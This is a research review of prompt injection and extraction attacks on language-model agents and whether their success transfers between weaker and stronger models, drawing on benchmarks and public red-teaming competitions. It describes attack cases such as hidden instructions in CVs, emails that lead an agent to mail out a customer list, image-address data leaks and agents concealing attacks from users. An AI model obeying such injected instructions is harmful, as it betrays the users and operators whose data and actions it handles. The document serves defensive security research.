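# Do prompt injection and extraction attacks transfer between weaker and stronger language models?

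## What are prompt injection and extraction attacks, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. An extraction attack makes a model reveal something its operator meant to keep private, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, usually hidden from users), documents the software has fetched for it, or records in a database. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Attacks can do more harm now because developers have turned models into agents by connecting them to tools they can act with, such as email, a browser or a database.

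Researchers test these attacks on particular models. People deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy usually care about a different model, often a newer and more capable one, so they need to know how far the results apply to it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the application combines it with the system prompt, the conversation so far and any fetched documents into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

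*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with attacks on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to receive instructions and input separately.

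Developers use role tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. The tags also set privilege. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat a web page that arrives through a tool as information, never as instructions to follow. Models learn to respect these tags in training, but imperfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with "role probes", small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text inside different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they placed an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags and gave it to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average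 probability of 85% that the text was reasoning and only 2% that it was user text. Style affected the result more than the tags did, and an attacker can choose the style of the text they inject. Reading activations requires a model's weights, so the finding applies to closed models only by analogy.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation. That condition matters because researchers are working on designs that would add some separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers several, including data blocks that the model cannot execute and outside policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. The survey describes delimiters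 and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary. The proof also doesn't establish how often prevention fails. A model that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails every second time are both imperfect, which is why so much of the research in this field measures failure rates.

### Direct, indirect, extraction

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker controls the queries or the resources the model takes in. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never interacts with the system directly,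 and the recruiter is the one harmed.

The goal of an extraction attack is to obtain secret information. An attacker who can type to the model may ask for the secret, while one who cannot may plant an instruction that makes the model send it out. In a jailbreak, a closely related attack, a user tries to get past the developer's restrictions on what the model may write. Much of the research on capability and attack success concerns jailbreaks, and although the techniques overlap, its results can be applied to injection only with some caution.

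### One email assistant in three settings

Suppose a travel agency gives its staff an assistant that summarises incoming email and can only generate text. A stranger who knows the agency's address controls only the body of one message. A successful injection makes the summary false, for example by omitting a complaint or making a fraudulent invoice look routine. The false summary does harm only if an employee believes it. Little data can leave the agency this way, but NIST notes that if the interface automatically displays images, the model can write an image address that carries data to the attacker's server. Someone with access to the chat window can also try to make the assistant recite its system prompt.

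The agency then lets the assistant answer questions from company files. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the software searches a collection and places the best-matching passages in the model's input. The attacker now needs one document in the collection, perhaps a hotel brochure that an employee saves to the shared folder. The injection works only if the search selects the passage and the model then obeys it. It can then reach every employee whose question brings up the brochure, for as long as the file stays there. Extraction can also reveal more, because the input may hold contract terms or salary figures that the person asking has no right to see. According to NIST, a plain request can be enough to make the model repeat, word for word, text that it was only supposed to summarise.

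Last, the assistant gets a tool for querying the customer table. The model writes a query, the software runs it, and the results are added to the model's input. An attacker who can type to the assistant controls the question, while one who is a customer controls a field in their own record, such as the line for special requests, which the model reads whenever an employee looks up that booking. The attacker's aim is to get other customers' passport numbers or, if the assistant's account can edit the table, to alter or delete bookings. Parameterised queries offer no protection when the model writes the command itself, because the database receives a valid query from an authorised account and runs it. For this reason David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers, and adds that this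 deputy is inherently confusable.

The settings also combine. If the assistant can read mail, query the table and send replies, a stranger with only an email address can send one message that leads the assistant to look up the customer list and mail it out. This attack uses indirect injection for extraction.

### What an attack success rate counts

Studies calculate attack success rates with different denominators. Some divide by the number of attempts, where each attempt is one text tried once. Others divide by the number of sessions, which are whole conversations in which the attacker may try several times, or by the number of test cases, each a fixed pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. These studies count a session or test case as a successful attack if any attempt succeeds.

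An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what is counted. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest against GPT-3, ChatGPT and Flan-T5-XXL in which 83.2% of formally submitted prompts succeeded, compared with 7.7% of those tried in the practice area. The rates differ because contestants tended to submit prompts that had already worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a public competition in which 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%).

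Simple probability accounts for much of this gap. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success within k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 1% chance per try, where an attacker with 392 tries succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The 392 comes from an earlier study, which reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 responses per request to pick from, while the older one had a single response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent 160 requests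 to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each with increased randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), a study of attacks on agents, reports that 18.3% of single injected prompts succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, and that 45.0% of test cases were broken within ten prompts. Ten independent attempts at 18.3% would have broken about 87% of cases. The likely reason for the gap is that some test cases are much easier than others, and repetition adds little where the chance of success is close to zero. For example, if p is 4% in half the cases and 0 in the other half, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts break only about 44% of the cases. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts,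 because p then rises over the attempts. The formula is a guide to how quickly small risks add up, but a poor substitute for measuring success within k attempts directly.

Errors in judging can also distort measured success rates. A program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but in text-only tests another language model often judges whether an attack succeeded. If the judge recognises a share t of true successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, the measured success rate is tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's mix of errors differs between the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same problem arises when comparing a weak model with a strong one, because the two write differently and the judge may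 make different errors on each.

### Three meanings of transfer

An attack transfers when an attacker finds it on one model, the source model, and it also works on another, the target model. Researchers transfer three different things from source to target.

In the narrowest sense, an attack transfers when the same text also works on another model. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed on the target. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on fifteen models. Because model output varies from run to run, a transfer rate should be compared with a baseline, the share of attacks that succeed again on the source model. A 40% transfer rate is a large drop from a 100% baseline but a small one from 50%. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again on the model where a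 contestant had first found them.

Transfer of a strategy or template is looser, because the attacker keeps the idea or frame and rewrites the details for each goal. The largest family of near-identical attacks in the same competition presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Its 63 attacks, all from one contestant, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Some of their success came from the contestant's repeated adjustments to the wording.

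The third thing that can transfer is the attacker. Yin and colleagues trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one succeeded, then tested it on six models it had not trained against. It writes new text for each case, so no particular wording has to work on more than one model. On five of the six models, a fixed template succeeded in 0% of single attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded in 6.6% to 71.4%, so testing only the template would have made those five models look immune.

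### Capability and robustness

Researchers can't directly measure capability, meaning a model's general performance, so they use stand-ins. Dziemian and colleagues used scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) related jailbreak success across more than 600 pairs of attacking and attacked models to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. MMLU-Pro still separates small models from middling ones, but the best models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to rank them. Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, works reasonably well as a stand-in within a family of models that share a training recipe. It is misleading for comparisons between families, and companies rarely publish it for closed models.

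None of these numbers measures robustness, which is resistance to attack. A developer can train a model on thousands of injection attempts and make it far harder to hijack without making it any better at chemistry. Panfilov and colleagues use "weak-to-strong" for attacks on a target more capable than its attacker, while Yin and colleagues call a target weak if it is easy to break. A reader who confuses these two senses will conclude from the wording alone that more capable models resist attacks better. Using "stronger" only for capability and "more robust" only for resistance keeps open the question of how the two are related.

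## Why might a more capable model be easier to attack, or harder?

An injected instruction does harm only if the model follows it and then manages to carry it out. Let f be the probability that a model starts to follow an injection it has read, and g the probability that it finishes the attacker's task once it has started. The attack success rate over test cases is then

α = f × g.

Greater capability nearly always raises g, because a model that can find the right record, fill in a form and recover from a wrong click can do the same for an attacker. Its effect on f is much less clear, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about f.

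### Reasons for f to rise, and reasons for it to fall

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of injections that make agents leak data, argues that better models may be more exposed. Models that use tools reliably are more likely to make a tool call when text prompts them to, and models that follow instructions closely may follow injected ones closely too. A longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, gives an attacker more room, and better reasoning helps a model carry out an injection with several steps. The study tested only one small model, Qwen2.5 7B (7 billion parameters), so these are untested predictions about larger models.

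The limiting case is also ambiguous, because "following instructions" covers both doing what a text asks and working out whose requests count. A model that did the first perfectly but couldn't do the second would be an ideal target. A model that did both perfectly would summarise the stranger's email to the travel agency and leave the customer table alone.

As models become more capable, they may get better at working out whose requests they should follow. A model that knows more about computers can recognise that a command would wipe a disk or post a password. Developers can also train this skill directly. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" is fine-tuning (further training after the main training) that teaches a model to respect the ranking that role tags express. Such training makes comparisons between models hard to interpret, because a developer may give it only to newer models. Those models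 would then be both more capable and more robust, even if capability contributed nothing to the robustness.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a weak model follows 60% of injections but finishes only 10% of the attacks it starts, for a success rate of 6%. A middling model also follows 60% but finishes 70%, for a success rate of 42%. A strong model trained against injection follows 20% and finishes 95%, for a success rate of 19%. The success rate rises and then falls as capability increases, although the share of injections followed never rises. The weak model has the lowest success rate, but it follows injections three times as often as the strong one.

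### Text tasks, 2022 to 2023

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. One winner tested prompt injection. Its prompt asked the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, showed a few solved examples and then gave a sentence that was itself a command. The organisers ran 1,000 such cases on models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations and measured loss, which is high when a model gives the correct continuation a low probability.

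The smallest models had high loss because they could not do the copying task. Loss fell until training reached about 10^21 operations, by which point models could pick up the pattern from the examples. Beyond that, loss rose again in every series, which McKenzie and colleagues attribute to larger models starting to follow the embedded command. At large scale, the models with the highest loss came from two series that developers had tuned to be helpful, OpenAI's GPT-3 FeedME and a set of Anthropic chatbots.

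The organisers call this curve an inverted U, which describes performance on the copying task rather than vulnerability to the injected command. Performance rose and then fell, so vulnerability rose once models could do the task. The smallest models were scored as failing because they could not do the task, but they would have looked secure if the organisers had counted only cases in which a model obeyed the command. Loss can also mislead, since it can rise when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer without obeying in any more cases.

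Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models of 1B to 540B parameters, the largest trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks performance fell and then recovered as models grew. They suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which medium-sized models learn to do before they learn to ignore it. In prompt injection, the distractor would be obeying the most recent command. Prompt injection was one of four tasks on which performance kept getting worse up to 540B. It became U-shaped only when the researchers put one solved example of the whole problem in the prompt, and even then the 540B model did little or no better than the 1B model. A U-shaped performance curve means that attack success rises with model size and then falls. In 2022 the evidence for that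 fall was thin and depended on including a solved example.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a broader test than the contest, which used single-line injections in a toy exercise. In BIPIA, models answered questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, or summarised news. The material contained an injection with one of 250 goals, such as making the model recommend fake antivirus software. Across 25 models, those rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.64 between rating and attack success. Attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time against GPT-4, the top-rated model, and 26.2% against GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with an average of 11.8%.

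Most of these attacks only required the model to include some text in its answer, which nearly any fluent model can do. So g was probably high for most of them, and the correlation is reasonable evidence that f itself rose with capability among the models of 2023. But the correlation is only 0.64, so the ratings account for about 41% of the variation in success. For example, only 8.0% of attacks succeeded against WizardLM-70B, the third-rated model, fewer than against many models rated well below it.

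The correlation vanished on code (−0.03). Yi and colleagues suggest that Arena votes measure general skill but are a poor measure of coding skill. They also noticed that GPT-4 was less likely to fall for attacks that altered a user's files or system than for attacks that only gathered information. It sometimes refused the first kind because it could tell what the code would do, an early case of capability helping a model recognise an attack. Overall, though, code attacks succeeded about as often against GPT-4 (28.6%) as against GPT-3.5-turbo (28.4%).

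### Agents in 2024

When a model has tools, g matters because the attacker now wants the model to act. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a calendar, and hid attackers' goals in the data that the tools returned. This produced 629 test cases. It used ordinary code to check the resulting state of the simulated bank account or inbox. It measured each model's utility without any attack, then the success rate of a generic injection posing as a message from the user.

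The more useful agents were generally easier to attack. Command-R+ completed 25.4% of its ordinary tasks, and 1.0% of attacks on it succeeded. The figures were 45.6% and 25.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 69.0% and 47.7% for GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues called this "potentially unsurprising", since a model that often fails its user's tasks will often fail the attacker's task even when it tries to follow the injected instructions. GPT-4o showed the same effect on one hard goal, which was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. It often did one of the two but never both.

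Claude 3 Opus is an exception to this pattern. It completed 66.6% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as GPT-4o, but only 11.3% of attacks against it succeeded, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's rate. That difference is far larger than the benchmark's margin of error, which is at most about four percentage points either way. High utility made a high attack success rate possible but not inevitable.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* and reported that attack success rises with model capability, then falls among the most capable models. They attribute the rise to better instruction following and the fall to more frequent refusals. Their main example is direct injection, where attacks succeeded 98.4% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60.4% of the time against GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused 20.1% of these requests, compared with 3.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

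Refusals can explain only part of that gap. Refusal rates differ by 17 percentage points and success rates by 38, so more than half of the gap must come from something else. Attack success did not fall among the most capable models under indirect injection, which is the greater worry for an agent that reads strangers' mail. GPT-4o had the highest success rate of the 13 models (62.5%), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59.7%), which refused more often than any other model. The decline at high capability therefore comes from a few models under one kind of attack.

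ASB also shows that weak agents can be vulnerable to attack. Qwen2-72B completed 4.0% of its ordinary tasks in the benchmark, but attacks against it succeeded 53.7% of the time on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 8.0% and 54.2%. This is probably because an ordinary task required the agent to use all of several correct tools, while the attack required it to call one tool, which the attacker had added to its toolkit and named in the injection. Low capability protects an agent only when the attacker's task is hard for it, and an attacker can choose an easy task.

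### Security by incompetence

When the attacker's task is hard, though, a model may follow an injection but fail to finish the task, so incompetence can hide much of its vulnerability. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured these two steps separately. Its agents browsed working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker could only do what any user can do there, such as opening an issue or writing a post, and had goals such as deleting a project or changing an account's email address. The user wanted something simple, such as a comment on a post. A language model judged whether the injection had diverted the agent, and a rule-based check determined whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

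In *WASP*, injections diverted agents in 16% to 86% of the 84 test cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues examined GPT-4o's runs by hand. In nearly half of them, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often got lost, clicking on irrelevant parts of the page while its written reasoning was still directed at the attacker's goal. They call this failure to complete attacks "security through incompetence".

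The two measurements give rough values for f and g. GPT-4o, working from annotated screenshots, was diverted in 36 of 84 cases, so f was 42.9%. The attacker reached the goal in 3 of those cases, so g was about 8%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was diverted in 72 of 84 cases, so f was about 86%. The attacker reached the goal in 14, so g was about 19%. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that the agents' limited abilities were holding the attackers back, and that hijacking could become more effective as agents improve.

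The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is flawed because they ran in different software, which can change an agent's performance a lot. o1's software offered web actions as tools, while GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both ran in software that gave them a text description of each page. Injections diverted GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about equally often (32.1% and 34.5%) and achieved the attacker's goal in one case and two cases respectively. The comparison with o1 is therefore suggestive, but *WASP* does not cleanly measure the effect of capability alone.

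Training models to rank instructions didn't stop injections either. GPT-4o-mini and o1 were both trained on the instruction hierarchy, and Evtimov and colleagues delivered all web content to them through tool messages, the lowest rank. Injections still diverted both models in more than half of the cases. A plain warning in the system prompt worked better for GPT-4o, cutting the rate from 42.9% to 22.6%. These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since revised their training.

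Attack success rates need to be read alongside utility. GPT-4o-mini with the instruction hierarchy and GPT-4o with a warning in its system prompt both had an end-to-end attack success rate of 0%, the lowest in the results. But while under attack, GPT-4o completed 86.9% of the user's very simple tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 29.8%. Injections diverted GPT-4o-mini 53.6% of the time, although it never completed the attacker's task. A company that replaced it with a more capable model would gain utility but could lose that protection.

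Zhang and colleagues combined both quantities into one score by multiplying utility without attacks by (1 − attack success rate). This puts useless agents at the bottom: Mixtral-8x7B, which completed no ordinary tasks, scores zero however few attacks succeed. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed every ordinary task, came first with 43.6% even though 56.4% of attacks on it succeeded, and few buyers would call that secure. It is better to report the two numbers separately, preferably along with the diversion rate.

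Benchmark designers can also reduce the problem by making the attacker's task easy. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) revises WASP for this reason, noting that an agent may "resist" an injection "only because following it is too much work". Its easiest attack needs only one click on a link to an outside site. If an agent doesn't click, it more plausibly resisted the injection, since almost any web agent could have clicked.

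### Size within one family

Model size is a reasonable stand-in for capability only within a family, so the table gives attack success rates for families that these studies tested at more than one size, with the smallest model first.

| Family and sizes | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat: 7B, 13B, 70B | Yi and colleagues, all tasks | 15.0%, 16.8%, 18.7% |
| Vicuna: 7B, 13B, 33B | Yi and colleagues, all tasks | 10.5%, 12.9%, 16.2% |
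| WizardLM: 13B, 70B | Yi and colleagues, all tasks | 7.9%, 8.0% |
| Gemma 2: 9B, 27B | Zhang and colleagues, indirect injection | 14.2%, 14.2% |
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B | Zhang and colleagues, indirect injection | 10.6%, 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | Zhang and colleagues, indirect injection | 6.4%, 12.1% |
| Qwen2: 7B, 72B | Zhang and colleagues, indirect injection | 9.0%, 21.4% |

Attack success rises with model size in five families and stays flat in two. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) ranks Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B by how well they follow instructions, rather than by size alone. Llama 3.3 70B, which follows instructions best, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. Fine-tuning against injection lowered the rate for all three models. Training models of several sizes with one identical recipe would have been ideal but cost too much, so the comparison relies on the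 assumption that Meta used similar recipes throughout the series. Every within-family comparison needs some such assumption.

The most recent scan of this kind includes smaller models and finds a less regular curve. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5, Alibaba's open-weight family, on 480 artificial prompts that combined 40 injected commands with six ways of framing them. The attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time at 0.5B, 37.5% at 1.5B, 37.1% at 3B, 47.0% at 7B and 42.5% at 14B. Without an attack, the smallest model completed only 75% of the tasks, while the three largest completed all of them. In this test, the low attack success rate at 0.5B may therefore partly reflect incompetence, but the differences from 3B upwards must have another cause.

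The dip at 14B may be due to chance or to how the model was run. It is 4.5 points, and chance alone could move the difference between two such rates by about six points either way, even if all 480 prompts counted as independent trials. Unlike the smaller models, the 14B model also ran with its weights rounded to four bits so that it would fit on one graphics card, and rounding can change a model's behaviour. The climb from 0.5B to 7B is about 15 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

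Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B have almost the same number of parameters, and both scored 100% on ordinary tasks. But 27.1% of attacks succeeded against Llama, a 20-point difference from Qwen. That gap is wider than any within the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues name the training recipe and conversation format as plausible causes but tested neither.

### Representing an injection and acting on it

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model that obeys an injected command fails to represent internally where the command came from. They wrote prompts in which the same command was sometimes a request to the model and sometimes part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. They trained probes, like those Ye and colleagues used, to tell the two cases apart from the model's activations. In the hardest version, quotation marks went with one role during training and with the other during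 testing, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail.

The probes scored 0.92 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. So the activations contain information that distinguishes instructions from data.

A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out where it affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B, which processes text through 28 layers in sequence, on pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. At a chosen layer, they copied the part of the activations that lies along the instruction-or-data direction from one run into the other. At layers 8, 12 and 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs,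 while copying everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%.

The model can therefore represent a command's role at a layer where changing that representation doesn't affect its behavior. In the size scan, which used an easier probing test, probes distinguished the two roles perfectly by layer 8 or earlier in all six models, yet those models still obeyed 27% to 47% of the injected commands. These results weaken the case that f will fall on its own as models understand their inputs better. A larger model may distinguish more clearly who wrote what and still not act on that distinction unless training teaches it to.

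The same experiments also give reason for caution about that inference. When Yu and colleagues used the instruction-or-data direction to steer the model away from obeying injections in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, attack success fell only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Steering with a direction computed from the difference between hijacked and unhijacked runs reduced it to 21.2%. This suggests that whether a model obeys an injection in a longer task doesn't depend only on the signal that the probes read. Editing activations also shows what a model is sensitive to, which may differ from how it normally reaches a decision. All the models were small by 2026 standards.

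### Which curves the evidence supports

Among similarly trained models in the same family, from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, attack success usually rises with capability or stays level. None of the families above had a lower rate at its largest size than at its smallest. Attack success follows a similar pattern, with exceptions, on tasks where the model only writes text. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), success against models that sort documents rises fairly steadily with size in Gemma-3 but varies irregularly in Qwen-3.

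A rise followed by a fall is plausible, and f and g together predict one whenever a developer's defensive training starts to take effect after g has levelled off. The evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of the small dip at 14B in the Qwen scan and the direct injections in ASB, where GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in its training as well as its capability.

A broader test found only a weak relation between capability and attack success. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, ran 19 models as agents with full command-line access on long tasks such as debugging and deploying software. Attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the most robust model and 41.9% against the least. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. This measures only a straight-line trend, so models of middling capability could still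 be the most vulnerable. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time, so the refusals that Zhang and colleagues credited in 2024 play almost no part here. Models that took more steps on their ordinary tasks fell to more attacks (a correlation of about 0.50). Persistent agents may also persist with the attacker's task, but run length alone can't be the cause, because longer runs of the same model did not go with more successful attacks.

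Attack success can also fall as models become more capable. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which the larger Claude 4.5 models were more robust than the smaller ones, but they attributed the differences between models more to family and training recipe than to raw capability.

Since g cannot exceed 1, a family's curve eventually depends on f alone, and f depends heavily on what the developer trained for. The results for small models don't show what f will be for the next large one. The results also depend on the test. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were 20 points apart on Yu and colleagues' artificial prompts, but their attack success rates on AgentDojo's Slack tasks were similar, at 34.6% and 32.5%. Gemma-2-9B, which is about the same size, had a rate of 82.5% on those tasks.

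Wei and colleagues had already found that such curves extrapolate badly, since performance kept getting worse on a larger model in only four of the eleven tasks. The Qwen scan gives a smaller example. Extending a straight line through its 0.5B and 7B results, on a log scale of model size, gives about 51% at 14B, but Yu and colleagues measured 42.5%. The same line gives about 47% for an 8B model, whereas the result for Llama-3.1-8B was 27.1%.

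## Does capability predict resistance among leading models?

The family scans stop at about 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the models that companies now connect to inboxes and code. Evidence on leading models comes mostly from two large public competitions, both run by the security company Gray Swan AI, and from system cards, which are the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The competitions provide better evidence because outsiders attacked many models under one set of rules. The system cards are more recent, but the developers have a stake in the results.

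### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attackers could type to the agent or hide text in data that it would read. In one deployment, the model was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's details. In another, it sold insulin, and the attacker had to get it to charge $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35. Every model broke its rules in every scenario at least once.

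Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, not attempts, and found success rates of 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct injection. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the indirect attacks did not cover all four kinds of goal in the competition.

Zou and colleagues plotted each model's GPQA score against the average success rate of attacks found on other models. More capable models resisted these attacks somewhat better, but they concluded from individual pairs of models that there was little or no consistent relation between capability and resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much higher on capability tests, yet was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. This second pair is weaker evidence because o4-mini was not in the competition, so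 no participant had tuned an attack against it, which may have lowered its attack success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues' Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested 13 models from 2025 with a narrower kind of attack. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved operating a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began mid-conversation. The attacker could read the conversation, knew which harmful action to cause, and controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

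An attack counted as successful if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and, in most scenarios, a language model also judged that the agent's reply hid the attack from the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This design suits a comparison of capability with resistance because the agent had only one turn to act and the harmful action resembled its ordinary work. Even the weaker models could probably carry it out. In the last section's terms, g was high, so the results mostly reflect f, the chance that a model starts to follow an injection. The organisers also hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and attack success rates did not clearly rise with the number of attackers.

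### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of r = −0.31 between attack success and GPQA Diamond score, with p = 0.3. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores, but if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. They correctly call the correlation weak and not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that capability makes no difference.

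A confidence interval shows why. The usual method converts r to a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate, adds the margin of error, and converts back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ≈ −0.32

standard error = 1/√(13 − 3) ≈ 0.32

95% interval for z: −0.94 to +0.30

95% interval for r: −0.74 to +0.29

At the lower end of this range, more capable models would be harder to attack, and capability would account for more than half of the variation in attack success. Choosing a more capable model would then be a good security policy. At the upper end, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The data are consistent with both, but they make it unlikely that more capable leading models are much easier to hijack.

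A study with 13 models could detect only a large effect, because a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is −0.31, researchers would need roughly 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting it, and there are far fewer leading models than that.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 13 models as independent. They came from nine developers, with three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon, and models from one developer share much of their training. The capability scores are also imperfect. Dziemian and colleagues took them from the research group Epoch AI and from Amazon's own report, but the competition ran most models with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) switched off. A published score from a run with thinking on would overstate the capability of the model that participants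 attacked.

*INFUSE* found a similar result with 19 models. Its correlation is −0.28, with a 95% interval of about −0.65 to +0.20 by the same method. Two small negative correlations are slightly stronger evidence than one, but I would not base a purchasing decision on either.

### Within families and between them

Within the Claude 4.5 family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. This pattern did not hold across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. That 3.7-point difference is more than four times the spread within Claude 4.5.

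This comparison supports Dziemian and colleagues' emphasis on training recipe, though scenarios where the agent operated a screen raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall attack success rate considerably. In those scenarios, 16.2% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 8.9% on tool use. Without them, it would still have been the easiest model to attack, but by a much smaller margin.

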